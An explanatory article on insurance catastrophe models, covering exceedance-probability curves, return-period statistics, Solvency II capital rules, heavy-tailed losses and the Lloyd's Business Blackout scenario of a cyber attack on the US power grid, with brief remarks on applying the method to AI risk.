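# Catastrophe models and insurance loss curves for cyber attacks and pandemics, and their use in AI risk assessment

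## What a catastrophe model is and who uses it

A catastrophe model is a computer simulation that estimates how much money a rare, very large event could cost and how likely each size of loss is in a given year. Specialist firms began selling hurricane and earthquake models to insurers in the 1980s, and the method has since spread to terrorism, cyber attacks and pandemics. Insurers call each of these causes of loss a peril. According to the Financial Protection Forum's *Catastrophe Risk Models* (2025), the models simulate tens or hundreds of thousands of plausible events, so they produce a range of possible losses with probabilities attached rather than a forecast.

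### Why averages fail

An insurer takes a fixed premium from each customer and in return pays for specified losses. It cannot know what any one policy will cost, but when it sells many policies and their losses are independent, the total is far easier to predict than any single loss. *GIM1130*, a page of the insurance manual of the British tax authority, HMRC, uses a hypothetical example in which thieves steal one car in ten each year. An insurer of ten cars expects one theft but has about a one-in-four chance of two or more, which would at least double its expected bill. An insurer of 100,000 cars expects 10,000 thefts and has a little under a 2% chance of more than 10,200 (the manual gives "about 1%", which is slightly low).

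All of this depends on independence. Suppose an insurer holds *n* policies, each with an uncertain loss of standard deviation σ, and every pair of losses has correlation ρ. The standard deviation of the average loss per policy is then

σ √( (1 − ρ)/n + ρ ).

If ρ is zero, this shrinks towards zero as *n* grows, but if ρ is positive, the second term remains however many policies the insurer sells. For the 100,000 cars, the number of thefts typically varies by about 95 from year to year if the thefts are independent. A correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by looking at two cars, raises that to about 3,000.

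Storm losses are far more correlated than that, because a wind that takes the roof off one house has probably damaged the house next door. Insurers use the word accumulation when one event causes losses on many policies. In the standard example, given in the American Academy of Actuaries' *Uses of Catastrophe Model Output* (2018), 1,000 insured homes scattered around Florida may pose no problem for an insurer, but 1,000 in coastal Miami-Dade County may threaten the company. Geography is the most familiar cause of accumulation, but not the only one. HMRC's *GIM1140* describes British insurers that covered lenders against the risk that a repossessed house would sell for less than the mortgage. In 1990 a downturn cost people their jobs and lowered house prices at the same time, so claims arrived together from all over the country.

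Insurers manage accumulation partly by choosing where to sell and by buying their own insurance from reinsurers. The Chicago Fed's *How Do Property and Casualty Insurers Manage Risk* (2015) describes a typical contract, in which a Californian fire insurer pays the first $10 million of claims in a bad season and five reinsurers each cover $20 million of the next $100 million. Insurers with concentrated risks buy much more of this protection. In 2013 Travelers, which insured customers in every US state, passed on 7.7% of its premiums to reinsurers, while Florida Peninsula, which sold almost nothing but Florida home insurance, passed on 58%.

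Reinsurers can take on only so much risk too, and some of it goes to investors through catastrophe bonds. Investors pay the principal at the start, collect interest, and get the principal back at the end of the term unless a defined catastrophe occurs. If it does, they lose some or all of the principal to the sponsor, the party that arranged the bond. The catastrophe may be defined by the sponsor's own losses or by measured quantities such as the size and spread of an outbreak.

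A disaster's economic loss is its whole cost to society, and its insured loss is the part that insurance policies pay. Hurricane Katrina caused more than $108 billion of damage in 2005, according to the Chicago Fed. Private insurers paid $41.1 billion on property and homeowners' claims and over $2 billion for offshore energy facilities, and the federal flood programme covered another $25.8 billion. The insured share was therefore about 40%, or about 64% if the public programme counts as insurance.

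### One house, from wind speed to claim

A catastrophe model has four parts: events, exposure, vulnerability and policy terms. The example of a masonry house near the coast in Miami-Dade, with $300,000 of cover on the structure, shows what each part does. The $300,000 is the sample value in the documentation of the Florida Public Hurricane Loss Model, FPHLM (2025), which a team at Florida International University runs.

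**Events.** The first step is to simulate hurricanes, because the historical record contains too few. Clark set out the method in *A Formal Approach to Catastrophe Risk Assessment and Management* (1986). She started from the 113 hurricanes that made landfall in the United States between 1900 and 1985, fitted probability distributions to their number per year, central pressure, size, forward speed and direction, and drew new storms from those distributions. She also smoothed the landfall counts along the coast, since a hurricane can strike a stretch that has no recorded landfall. Each simulated storm then moves inland, and the wind at any place depends on how far that place is from the band of strongest winds and how many hours have passed since landfall. Say that one such storm brings 130 mph winds to the house.

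**Exposure** is the record of what the insurer covers and where. The Florida model asks for 43 fields per home, including the year of construction, the shape of the roof and how it is attached to the walls. Mistakes in this record affect every later step of the model. *Evolution of Earthquake Risk Modeling* (Grossi, Dong and Boissonnade, 2008) gives the example of an insurer entering a wood-frame house as masonry.

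**Vulnerability.** Engineers' damage functions convert the wind speed into damage as a percentage of the building's value. For houses, the Florida model uses a table of the probability of each level of damage at each wind speed. For illustration, this example assumes that average damage to this house at 130 mph is 20%, or $60,000.

**Policy terms.** The standard hurricane deductible in Florida is 2% of the insured value, which is $6,000 here. The owner bears that amount and the insurer pays the remaining $54,000, so the insured loss is smaller than the economic loss even for one building.

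The insurer's bill also depends on how damage varies around the average. If half of all such houses were undamaged and the other half lost 40% of their value, mean damage would still be 20%, but the insurer would pay $114,000 on each damaged house and nothing on the rest, an average of $57,000. Models therefore track the spread of damage as well as the mean. A deductible removes a larger share of small losses than of large ones. In the Academy's example portfolio, the 2% deductible removes 28% of modelled hurricane losses in Miami-Dade and 73% in inland Orange County, where winds are weaker and most claims would be small.

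The program repeats these steps for every insured building in the storm's path, adds up the payments, and applies any reinsurance. Then it does the same for every other simulated storm. The result is a list of events, each with a yearly rate and a loss. Modellers use this list to draw the exceedance-probability curve, which shows, for each size of loss, the chance of a larger one in a given year. In Insurance Journal's *The Evolution of Catastrophe Modeling Since Hurricane Andrew* (2022), Karen Clark put the chance of a $150 billion insured hurricane loss in the United States at about 1% a year.

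Modellers divide the calculation in different ways, but the arithmetic is the same. The Academy separates the event from its local intensity and treats exposure as input data. NAIC's *Catastrophe Models (Property)*, a page from the association of US state insurance regulators, treats exposure as a module and local intensity as part of the hazard.

### From pin maps to Hurricane Andrew

Fire insurers in the nineteenth century stuck pins in wall maps to avoid covering too many buildings that a single fire could destroy. Churney and Ma (2012), both of the modelling firm AIR Worldwide, describe how the practice spread to windstorm insurance in the 1930s and then died out by the 1960s and 1970s, because it was slow and there had been no major catastrophe to justify the work. Over the next two decades, the population density of the southeast Atlantic coast rose by 75%. Meanwhile, scientists were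 learning to estimate how often earthquakes would shake a given place (Allin Cornell's method dates from 1968), and Don Friedman at the insurer Travelers was using a computer to estimate the damage that past disasters would do to present-day property.

According to PropertyCasualty360 (2012), full probabilistic models for insurers grew out of a request in the mid-1980s, when Commercial Union Assurance asked Clark, then an employee, to work out the most it should expect to lose to a hurricane. Her 1986 paper explained why past losses were a poor guide. The 1906 San Francisco earthquake cost $364 million, or $4.5 billion in 1985 dollars, yet some estimates of the loss from the same earthquake in the 1980s exceeded $30 billion because the property exposed to it had changed. In 1987 Clark founded the firm that became AIR Worldwide, and a competitor, Risk Management Solutions, started at Stanford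 the following year.

Few insurers paid attention to catastrophe models until Hurricane Andrew struck southern Florida on 24 August 1992. Most were still estimating hurricane losses from rules of thumb based on premiums. AIR had about 30 clients at the time, according to Claims Journal's *Cat Models Impact After Hurricane Andrew* (2017). Within hours of the hurricane striking, AIR announced that insured losses could reach $13 billion, but the industry did not believe it. Insured losses came to $15.5 billion, out of an economic loss that later accounts put between $23 billion and $26 billion. Most counts put the number of insurers that failed at nine, though AIR's is eleven. PropertyCasualty360 (2007) reports that the insolvencies left nearly 25,000 claims unpaid, worth $500 million.

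Hurricane Andrew made the reputation of catastrophe models, but insurers adopted them more slowly than most accounts suggest. Grossi and her co-authors, who worked for the modelling firm Risk Management Solutions and so had an interest in the figure, estimate that only 10% to 12% of property insurers used models in March 1994, nineteen months after the storm, against about 90% in 2008. Between those dates, insurers learned from the Northridge earthquake of January 1994, which broke along an unmapped fault, that a very profitable record can hide the risk of a large loss. From 1970 to 1994, Californian earthquake insurers paid claims worth 26% of the premiums they collected if Northridge is excluded, and 207% if it is included.

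The $13 billion estimate was a limited success. It tested whether AIR could estimate the loss from a known storm, and it came out somewhat low. It could not test the modelled rate at which such storms arrive, because one storm gives almost no information about that rate. Clark had conceded in 1986 that there are no actual data to compare with the modelled loss distribution, so a modeller can only check the assumptions separately, by asking whether the simulated storms resemble recorded ones and whether the damage functions reproduce the losses of real storms. Both checks are at least possible for hurricanes.

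### Who uses the output

Insurers use catastrophe models to set prices. In the Academy's example, the premium is the average annual loss, which is the expected cost per year over all simulated events, plus expenses and a charge for risk. For a Miami-Dade home, the modelled hurricane loss is $7.60 a year per $1,000 of cover. The risk charge is $15.21, twice as much, because the insurer has to hold capital against a bad year, and expenses add $8.44. The premium on a home with $207,500 of cover is about $6,480, less than a quarter of which is expected loss. The premium for the same home in Orange County would be about $306. Insurers also use the models to decide how much reinsurance to buy and which properties to accept, since a house that is a fair risk alone may add too much to the insurer's existing concentration of risk.

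A reinsurer uses the high-loss end of the curve to estimate how often losses will reach the layer it has agreed to cover, and what to charge for it. Catastrophe-bond investors use it in much the same way, to estimate their chance of losing principal and decide what interest they would need to hold the bond. The modellers' shared definitions also help buyers and sellers agree on terms.

US regulators use modelled losses to check solvency. The formula for the capital a property insurer must hold includes its modelled losses at specified probabilities. Regulators also scrutinize the models, partly because users can alter little of their inner workings. In Florida, an insurer that bases its home-insurance rates on a hurricane model may use only models that a state commission, created in 1995, has found acceptable. Critics quoted in PropertyCasualty360 (2008) called hurricane models "black boxes"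 that inflated the profits of insurers and reinsurers.

### Cyber attacks and pandemics

Cyber attacks and pandemics lack much of what made hurricane modelling workable. Clark had 86 years of storm records, whereas Pain (2023), in *Cyber Risk Accumulation*, a study for the Geneva Association, a global association of insurance companies, found little meaningful loss history for cyber attacks and none for truly catastrophic ones. Severe pandemics are rare, and the usual benchmark is still the influenza of 1918. Neither peril is confined to one region. Companies on different continents run the same software and infections travel with passengers, so an insurer cannot escape accumulation by spreading its policies geographically. People also change the course of these events. Attackers pick their targets and adapt to defences, and the toll of an outbreak depends on how quickly governments and the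 public respond. In Artemis' *World Bank launches pandemic risk market, backed by cat bonds*, the World Bank argued for its pandemic bonds on the grounds that early funding lowers the total cost of an outbreak. Modellers have built loss curves for both perils, though Pain judged the cyber models immature and found that insurers had only partly brought them into their underwriting and capital decisions.

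Catastrophe models are attractive for AI risk assessment because they put different kinds of events on one scale. An insurer can compare hurricanes and earthquakes by the yearly chance that each causes losses above a given sum. The harms that people fear from AI are more varied, from disabled computer networks to deaths from disease, and insurance would pay for only part of them. Applying the method to AI raises the question of whether one unit can measure all these harms, and whether that unit can be money.

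## From a list of events to an exceedance-probability curve

An example with four events shows how modellers turn a catastrophe model's list of events, called the event set, into an exceedance-probability curve. Suppose a $1 billion event happens 0.10 times a year on average, a $5 billion event 0.04 times, a $20 billion event 0.01 times and a $100 billion event 0.002 times.

### The largest loss in a year

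A rate is an expected number of occurrences, so converting it to a probability requires an assumption about timing. Modellers usually assume a Poisson process, in which each event has a constant average rate and one occurrence doesn't change the chance of another. Suppose an event has an annual rate of λ, and the year is divided into *n* short intervals, each with a λ/*n* chance of containing the event. The chance that none contains it is (1 − λ/*n*)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λ) as the intervals shrink.

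The year's largest loss stays below some amount *x* only if no event costing *x* or more occurs. Because the events are independent, their chances of not occurring multiply, which means that the rates in the exponents add. Let Λ(*x*) be the sum of the rates of all events that cost at least *x*. Then

P(largest loss in the year is at least *x*) = 1 − e^(−Λ(*x*)).

For $20 billion, Λ is 0.01 + 0.002 = 0.012, and the formula gives 1.19%. Repeating this for each loss gives the exceedance-probability curve:

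| Loss | Yearly rate | Rate × loss | Rate of losses at least this large | Yearly chance of a loss at least this large | Return period |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1bn | 0.10 | $0.1bn | 0.152 | 14.1% | 7.1 years |
| $5bn | 0.04 | $0.2bn | 0.052 | 5.07% | 20 years |
| $20bn | 0.01 | $0.2bn | 0.012 | 1.19% | 84 years |
| $100bn | 0.002 | $0.2bn | 0.002 | 0.20% | 500 years |

The yearly chance of an event is almost equal to its rate when the event is rare, but lower when it is common, because some years contain more than one event. Losses of at least $1 billion arrive every 6.6 years on average, but their return period, one divided by the yearly chance, is 7.1 years. The documentation of Aggregate, a software package for actuarial calculations, gives the extreme example of an event that happens once a month on average. Such an event is almost certain to happen in any given year, so its return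 period on this definition is about one year.

The Poisson assumption matters little for the largest losses. The Casualty Actuarial Society paper *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* (2021) has an example with five classes of hurricane whose yearly probabilities sum to 9%. If only one hurricane can strike in a year, as the example assumes, the chance of any hurricane is 9.0%. The paper's table instead treats the classes as independent, which gives 8.7%, and Poisson arrivals would give 8.6%. For the Category 5 storm, all three methods give 0.30%.

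### The year's total

Modellers call the curve in the table the occurrence curve. It suits a reinsurance contract that pays per event. But an insurer can also fail after several moderate events in one year. To assess that risk, it needs the aggregate curve, which gives the chance that the year's total loss exceeds each amount.

No formula as short as the one above gives the aggregate curve, so modellers simulate it:

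1. Draw the number of events in the year from a Poisson distribution whose mean is the sum of all the rates, here 0.152.
2. For each event, pick a row of the list with probability proportional to its rate. The $1 billion event comes up 66% of the time, the $5 billion event 26%, the $20 billion event 7% and the $100 billion event 1%.
3. Add up the losses.
4. Repeat for many thousands of years and rank the totals from highest to lowest.

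Each simulated year's total loss is the sum of a Poisson number of randomly drawn losses, so it follows a compound Poisson distribution. Ranking these totals from largest to smallest gives the exceedance-probability curve. Verisk, the parent company of the modelling firm AIR, uses catalogues of 10,000 simulated years. In such a catalogue, the 40th-largest total has an exceedance probability of 40/10,000, or 0.4%, and so a return period of 250 years.

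In the four-event example, the chance that a year's largest loss exceeds $20 billion is 0.20%, and the chance that its total loss exceeds $20 billion is 0.33%. The difference comes mostly from years in which a $1 billion or $5 billion event accompanies the $20 billion one. *Notes on Using Property Catastrophe Model Results* (Homer and Li, 2017) shows a larger gap in a table of four simulated years. The worst year has two events, with losses of 500 and 300, so it counts as 500 on the occurrence curve and 800 on the aggregate curve.

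The two curves diverge more when more years have multiple large events. *Exceedance Probability in Catastrophe Modeling* also plots both curves for deaths from US tropical cyclones between 1851 and 2010, counting storms that killed at least 25 people. The calculation is the same for deaths as for dollars. The curves nearly coincide because few years had more than one such storm. The far ends of the two curves also converge when losses from individual events vary enormously, because most of the loss in a terrible year then nearly always comes from one event.

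Events can also cluster, as hurricanes do in an active season. Homer and Li give a version of the formula with a parameter for the strength of the clustering. Setting that parameter to 1 in the four-event example lowers the chance of at least one event in a year from 14.1% to 13.2%, but raises the chance of two or more from 1.0% to 1.7%, because the same average number of events falls in fewer years.

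The simulation so far gives each event a fixed loss. Real models also include the spread around each event's average loss, which *Rapidly bounding the exceedance probabilities of high aggregate losses* (2015) calls secondary uncertainty. In the vendor event list that Homer and Li describe, each row has an average loss, a standard deviation and a maximum, and the simulation draws a random loss from a distribution with those properties. If the $20 billion event were equally likely to cost $10 billion or $30 billion, its average would not change, but the 1-in-200 loss would rise from $20 billion to $30 billion.

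### What each statistic leaves out

The **average annual loss** is the sum of each event's rate times its loss, which is $0.7 billion in the example. No year has that loss, because 86% of years have none and the rest have at least $1 billion. The standard deviation of the yearly total is about $5 billion, seven times the average, and four-fifths of the variance comes from the $100 billion event. The $5 billion, $20 billion and $100 billion events each add $0.2 billion to the average, although an insurer could pay for the smallest out of several years' premiums and the largest might bankrupt it.

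The **probable maximum loss** is the loss at a chosen return period. Aggregate traces the phrase to fire underwriters in the early 1900s, who used it for the largest loss a building was likely to suffer from one fire if its protection systems worked. For a large office block, that could mean four to six floors. In catastrophe modelling, the 1-in-200 loss is the smallest amount that has at most a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. In the example, it is $20 billion, because the chance of a loss above $20 billion is 0.20%, while the chance of a loss above $5 billion is 1.19%. The 1-in-1,000 loss is $100 billion.

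Despite its name, the probable maximum loss can be exceeded, and it does not depend on how large the losses beyond it are. If the $100 billion event cost $1 trillion instead, the 1-in-200 loss would still be $20 billion, but the average annual loss would rise from $0.7 billion to $2.5 billion. People also use the term loosely. Homer and Li warn that it usually refers to the largest single event, sometimes to the year's total, and sometimes simply to a large loss.

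The **tail value at risk** is the average loss in the years worse than a chosen return period. Beyond 1-in-200, the example has 0.5% of years to average over. The $100 billion event strikes in 0.2% of years, and in the other 0.3% the largest loss is $20 billion, so the result is

(0.2 × $100bn + 0.3 × $20bn) / 0.5 = $52bn.

Using yearly totals instead of largest events raises this figure from $52 billion to about $53 billion. Replacing the $100 billion event with a $1 trillion one raises the $52 billion to about $412 billion, so this statistic reflects a change that the probable maximum loss misses. However, it depends heavily on the $100 billion event, which accounts for 77% of the $52 billion and for which a modeller would have the least evidence.

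The ratio of the 1-in-100 loss to the average loss varies widely between portfolios. *AIR's 2013 Global Exceedance Probability Curve* (2013) estimates that insured losses worldwide from all the perils AIR Worldwide models average $67.4 billion a year, and that the 1-in-100 total is $219.4 billion, a little over three times as much. In the four-event example, the 1-in-100 loss is almost 29 times the average. The ratio is lower for the worldwide portfolio because it has many losses every year, which makes its annual total steadier, while the example has no losses in most years.

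### Why probable maximum losses do not add

Average annual losses can be added across perils. If one peril costs $2 billion a year on average and another costs $3 billion, together they cost an average of $5 billion a year, whether or not they are related. Losses at a given return period generally can't be added this way, and Verisk calls doing so a common error.

Suppose two independent perils each have a 0.4% chance per year of causing a $100 billion loss and otherwise cause no loss. The 1-in-200 loss for each peril alone is zero, because 0.4% is less than 0.5%. The chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.996², or 0.8%, so the 1-in-200 loss for the pair is $100 billion. An insurer that looked at each peril's 1-in-200 loss separately would conclude that it needed no capital for either. Average annual losses, however, can be added, so the pair's is $0.8 billion, the sum of $0.4 billion for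 each peril.

Adding losses at the same exceedance probability more often overstates the combined loss than understates it. In a simplified Verisk example with ten simulated years, the 1-in-5 loss is $888 million for hurricanes and $215 million for earthquakes. The 1-in-5 loss for both together is $888 million, not the sum of $1,103 million, because the second-worst year overall, which sets the 1-in-5 loss, had no earthquake. Another example has one portfolio in Florida and another in Texas and Louisiana. Adding their losses at the 1% level overstates the combined loss by about 9%, but adding them at the 5% level understates it by about 1%. Adding their average annual losses gives the combined average to the dollar.

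The right method is to add the losses within each simulated year and then rank the years. Tail values at risk are safer to add, because their sum can exceed the combined tail value at risk but never fall below it. The two perils above each have a tail value at risk of $80 billion beyond 1-in-200, which sums to $160 billion, while the pair together has about $100 billion.

### The 1-in-200 standard

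European insurers must hold enough capital to absorb a 1-in-200-year loss. Recital 64 of the EU's Solvency II directive, as published on EUR-Lex, aims for ruin to happen "no more often than once in every 200 cases", which means an insurer should have at least a 99.5% chance of meeting its obligations over the next twelve months. The binding rule, Article 101, sets the required capital at the fall in an insurer's own funds (roughly its assets minus its liabilities) that has a 0.5% chance of being exceeded in a year. EIOPA, the European insurance regulator, reproduces the article in *Calculation of the Solvency Capital Requirement*. The UK kept the same test after leaving the EU, in the Prudential Regulation Authority's *General Provisions for the Calculation of the SCR*.

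The standard covers the whole insurer, not one peril. It takes in falling investments, defaulting debtors and operational failures as well as insurance claims, so a 1-in-200 hurricane loss is only one ingredient. An insurer can calculate the total with its own model if the regulator approves it. Otherwise it uses a standard formula, which sets a 99.5% requirement for each type of risk and combines them with correlation coefficients, as EIOPA's text of Article 104 describes. For two risks with requirements *A* and *B* and correlation ρ, the combined requirement is

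√(*A*² + *B*² + 2ρ*AB*).

Two requirements of €100 million with a correlation of 0.25 combine to about €158 million. This method is exact if losses follow a normal distribution, but catastrophe losses do not. For the two $100 billion perils, *A* and *B* are both zero, so the combined requirement is zero at any correlation. Real categories of risk contain many possible losses, so the error is rarely that large.

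Changes to the EU rules take effect on 30 January 2027, but according to Debevoise's *European Commission Adopts Amendments to the Solvency II Delegated Regulation* (2026), the changes to capital requirements mainly concern shares and securitised debt. Other bodies use different points on the curve. Homer and Li report that AM Best, an agency that rates insurers, asks for the 1-in-100 wind loss and the 1-in-250 earthquake loss.

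Return periods invite several misreadings:

- **That a 1-in-200 loss comes once every 200 years.** If the chance is 0.5% each year, there is a 37% chance of no such loss in 200 years and a 26% chance of two or more. Over ten years the chance of at least one is 4.9%. A loss last year does not make next year safer.
- **That the figure describes the next 200 years.** It is a statement about the coming year only. Verisk's 10,000-year catalogue is 10,000 versions of next year, not a forecast of the next ten millennia.
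- **That it belongs to the event.** A storm that causes a Florida insurer's 1-in-200 loss may cost a Texan insurer almost nothing.
- **That it applies to the whole industry.** If 200 insurers each held exactly the required capital, one would run out of it each year on average. A catastrophe that hit all of them could make many fail together after a long run of years with no failures.

### Randomness and doubt

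An exceedance-probability curve describes aleatory uncertainty, or randomness. A modeller who knew that a $100 billion event had exactly a 0.2% chance of happening each year still could not say whether it would happen next year. The modeller may also be unsure whether the chance is 0.2% or 1%. This is epistemic uncertainty, and a single curve cannot express it.

Simulating more years does not reduce uncertainty about the event rates entered in the list. The $100 billion event, entered at 0.002 a year, occurs about 20 times in a 10,000-year simulation, give or take four or five. In a million years its frequency settles very close to 0.2%, whether or not the entered rate is correct.

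Historical records only weakly constrain the probability of very large losses. A loss might be so large that none like it appears in 86 years of data, the length of the hurricane record Clark used in 1986. If the yearly probability of such a loss were 0.1%, the chance of seeing none in 86 years would be 92%. At 0.5% the chance would be 65%, and at 2% it would still be 18%. The absence of such a loss is therefore evidence for the lower figures, but it does not rule out 2%, which is twenty times the lowest.

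The French actuarial researcher Frezal (2017), in *Insurance Regulation*, thinks this makes the 1-in-200 standard unscientific. He argues that insurers often fit a curve to about 15 years of usable data, then extrapolate to a point far beyond anything they have observed, where nothing guarantees that the same curve holds. If a stock market fell by 50%, for example, a run might deepen the fall to 80%, or the authorities might suspend trading and stop it. Both outcomes are plausible and imply different tails, and data from a few ordinary years cannot show which is right.

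This is a strong objection to extending a curve fitted to past losses. It is weaker against a hurricane model, because modellers can check its storms and damage functions against records, though they still have to extrapolate the rate of the rarest storms. Frezal recommends calculating and publishing the margins of error.

Comparing models is one way to see how wide those margins are. When several firms ran their cyber models on the same 46 US companies, RMS reported that the highest 1-in-100 loss was 4.1 times the lowest, and at 1-in-10,000 the ratio was 6.7, even after leaving out one outlier. Someone using only one of those models would have seen a single curve and not this spread.

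Users who have several models often blend them, and the result depends on the method. Suppose one model assigns a $100 billion loss a 0.8% yearly chance and another assigns it no chance. Averaging the probabilities gives 0.4%, so the blended 1-in-200 loss is zero. Averaging the two models' 1-in-200 losses gives $50 billion, a loss that cannot occur in either model. Homer and Li describe both methods and note that averaging the dollar amounts has become common practice because it is intuitive. Neither method is obviously right, and the single number each produces does not show how much the models disagree.

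Some of the uncertainty comes from events missing from the list, which the calculation treats as having a rate of zero. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the main obstacle to estimating catastrophic risk from advanced AI. It points out that even the simplest compound Poisson model requires a distribution of losses, and that specifying one requires some knowledge of what could go wrong.

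### Heavy tails and the average

The average annual loss can be added across perils and uses every event in the list, but for some perils it depends mainly on how large the biggest events in the list are.

Suppose that the yearly rate of events costing at least *x* billion dollars is 0.1/*x*^α, for *x* of 1 or more. This is a power law, and the exponent α controls how quickly large events become rare. If α is 1, losses of at least $1 billion happen once in 10 years, losses of at least $10 billion once in 100 years, and losses of at least $100 billion once in 1,000 years. The average annual loss equals the area under this curve of rates. If the modeller counts every event above some cut-off *c* as costing exactly *c*, the area for α = 1 is

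0.1 × (1 + ln *c*) billion dollars a year.

When α is 1, the average loss grows with the logarithm of the cut-off, which has no upper limit. Each tenfold rise in the cut-off adds events that are ten times larger and ten times rarer, so it always adds the same amount to the average, about $0.23 billion. When α is above 1, frequency falls faster than size grows, and the average approaches a finite limit. When α is below 1, the added events are larger by more than they are rarer, so each tenfold rise adds more than the last.

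| Cut-off | Average annual loss, α = 1.5 | Average annual loss, α = 1 | Average annual loss, α = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100bn | $0.28bn | $0.56bn | $1.1bn |
| $1tn | $0.29bn | $0.79bn | $2.4bn |
| $10tn | $0.30bn | $1.02bn | $5.0bn |
| $100tn | $0.30bn | $1.25bn | $10.3bn |

The 1-in-200 loss is the same in every row of a column, at about $7 billion for α = 1.5, $20 billion for α = 1 and $72 billion for α = 0.7. The tail value at risk is even more sensitive to the cut-off than the average. For α = 1, it is $52 billion with a cut-off of $100 billion and $190 billion with a cut-off of $100 trillion.

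Past losses rarely show which column applies, because the exponent has to be estimated from the few largest events on record. An insurer can partly avoid the problem because the most it can lose is the sum of its policy limits. Society's losses have no contractual limit. The $100 trillion in the last row is somewhat less than the world's yearly output, and a severe enough catastrophe could cost several years of output. A modeller who publishes an average annual loss for a peril with α at or below 1 therefore has to publish the cut-off too, because changing the cut-off can change the average several-fold.

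## The Lloyd's scenario of an attack on the US power grid

A modeller who cannot estimate how often an event will happen can still estimate its cost with a scenario, which is one event worked out in detail, with or without a probability. *Business Blackout* (2015), by the London insurance market Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies, presents a scenario of a cyber attack on the US power grid. Insurers had almost no history of cyber claims at the time, so there was no loss curve from which to pick an event.

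In the scenario, an unidentified group plants malware in power-station control rooms and uses it on a July day to damage 50 large generators in the northeastern United States. The grid becomes unstable, and 93 million people in 15 states and Washington DC lose power.

### The blackout

The affected region produces 32% of US output. About half of it has power again within three days, but some areas wait weeks. The Cambridge team drew a restoration curve for each of three variants, S1, S2 and X1, showing the share of the region without power each day. The area under the curve, measured in "city-days", is the average number of days a resident goes without power. If half the region were without power for two days and power then returned everywhere, the total would be one city-day.

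| Variant | Damaged generators | Weeks until 90% have power | City-days | Lost sector revenue | GDP at risk over five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 50 | 2 | 3.78 | $60.9bn | $243bn |
| S2 | 50 | 3 | 8.08 | $130.2bn | $544bn |
| X1 | 100 | 4 | 13.83 | $222.8bn | $1,024bn |

In the scenario, the length of the blackout depends more on power companies' caution than on the damage to generators. The companies hold back undamaged plants because they do not yet know what wrecked the others. The 50 damaged generators supply about 18,000 MW. Demand in the region peaks at 194,000 MW and averages about 109,000 MW, so the remaining plants could meet it in most hours.

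Real blackouts have tended to be either widespread or long. The technical appendix, *Business Blackout Appendix 2* (2015), lists the largest US outages between 2002 and 2014. In the northeastern blackout of August 2003, 22,934 MW was lost and the outage ended after a little over three days. Hurricane Ike cut off more than two million customers in Texas in 2008, and that outage lasted 19 days. The two longest outages on the list lasted about 23 days, but each affected fewer than 200,000 customers.

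Undelivered electricity reflects both how widespread an outage is and how long it lasts. At average demand, S1 loses 9.9 terawatt-hours (TWh), compared with 1.8 TWh for the 2003 entry and 3.7 TWh for the larger of two entries for Ike, even assuming nobody in those outages regained power until the last day. A malware blackout might well last longer than an accidental one, since operators would have to find out which plants were infected before trusting any of them. But no real event shows how much longer, and every later number in the scenario depends on the blackout's length.

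### From lost power to lost output

The two grid regions use 951 TWh a year, so 3.78 days without power leaves 9.85 TWh undelivered. The Cambridge team multiplied this by the value of lost load, which is the cost to a user of each undelivered kilowatt-hour. The values come from a survey of 267 business locations in Austria, because no equally detailed study existed for the United States. For a 48-hour outage, they are $2.21 per kilowatt-hour for households, $3.14 for manufacturers and $37.08 for shops and wholesalers, compared with an electricity price of about 12 cents.

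Shops and wholesalers go without 0.387 TWh in S1, which gives a loss of $14.35 billion. They account for 4% of the missing electricity but almost a quarter of the total loss, so the total depends a good deal on whether American shops resemble Austrian ones. The cost per hour usually falls as an outage goes on, but estimates beyond 48 hours are scarce, so the team applied the 48-hour value throughout and called this a worst case.

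The estimated loss of $60.9 billion looks high. The region's output in 2013 was $4.97 trillion, or $13.6 billion a day, so 3.78 days of output come to about $51 billion. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because revenue includes the cost of bought-in supplies and $7.5 billion of the loss falls on households. Still, backup generators and postponed purchases ought to push the true loss below full output.

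The $243 billion of GDP at risk comes from a separate calculation. GDP at risk is the output lost over five years compared with a forecast without the event. The team assumed that labour productivity and consumption fall by half in the blackout region, which holds 29.5% of the US population, for 3.78 days of a quarter. That is a national fall of

0.5 × 0.295 × 3.78 / 91 ≈ 0.61%

for one quarter. By the same method, a complete halt to the region's exports takes 1.32% off national exports. The team then fed these shocks into a model of the US economy run by the consultancy Oxford Economics, together with a fall in market confidence of 5% in S1, 10% in S2 and 20% in X1.

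A 0.61% fall in one quarter's output is worth less than $30 billion, so most of the $243 billion must come from effects that continue after the power returns. Output recovers to its forecast path before the end of the third year. Lloyd's expects firms to relocate and foreign investors to go elsewhere after a long outage, which is why GDP at risk rises faster than city-days. X1 has 3.7 times the city-days of S1 but 4.2 times the loss. The direction of this effect is plausible, but its size depends heavily on the confidence figures, which are round numbers that look like judgements.

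### Who would claim

Insurers pay for only part of this. The Cambridge team estimated the claims from each group of policyholders:

| Claimant | S1 | S2 | X1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power generators | $4.5bn | $6.3bn | $13.1bn |
| Suppliers that the generators sue | $2.3bn | $2.4bn | $3.2bn |
| Companies without power: interruption cover for a failed utility | $6.8bn | $15.7bn | $25.5bn |
| Companies without power: lawsuits and spoiled stock | $3.7bn | $7.0bn | $13.4bn |
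| Companies elsewhere: missing supplies and lawsuits | $3.7bn | $8.0bn | $15.3bn |
| Households | $0.5bn | $0.5bn | $0.5bn |
| Cancelled events | $0.1bn | $0.1bn | $0.3bn |
| **Total** | **$21.4bn** | **$40.0bn** | **$71.1bn** |
| **Share of GDP at risk** | **8.8%** | **7.3%** | **6.9%** |

Physical damage to the generators costs insurers $0.6 billion in S1, or 3% of the total. Lost business accounts for most of the rest. The estimate also includes about 1.2 million household claims of $400 each. This amount is the same in every variant because a freezer's contents spoil after about a day, however long the blackout lasts.

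The largest item is business interruption cover with a "suppliers extension", which pays a company for income it loses when a utility fails. The team counted 40,000 large facilities in the region, assumed that 95% of them have this cover, and set the payment at about $600,000 a day. At that rate, $6.8 billion pays for roughly 11,300 days of closure, an average of less than a third of a day per insured facility. The payments therefore go to the few facilities that lose power for longer than both their backup fuel and the policy's waiting period last. The usual waiting period is 28 days, by which time more than 90% of the region has power even in S1, so the estimate depends heavily on how many policies have waits of 14 or 7 days.

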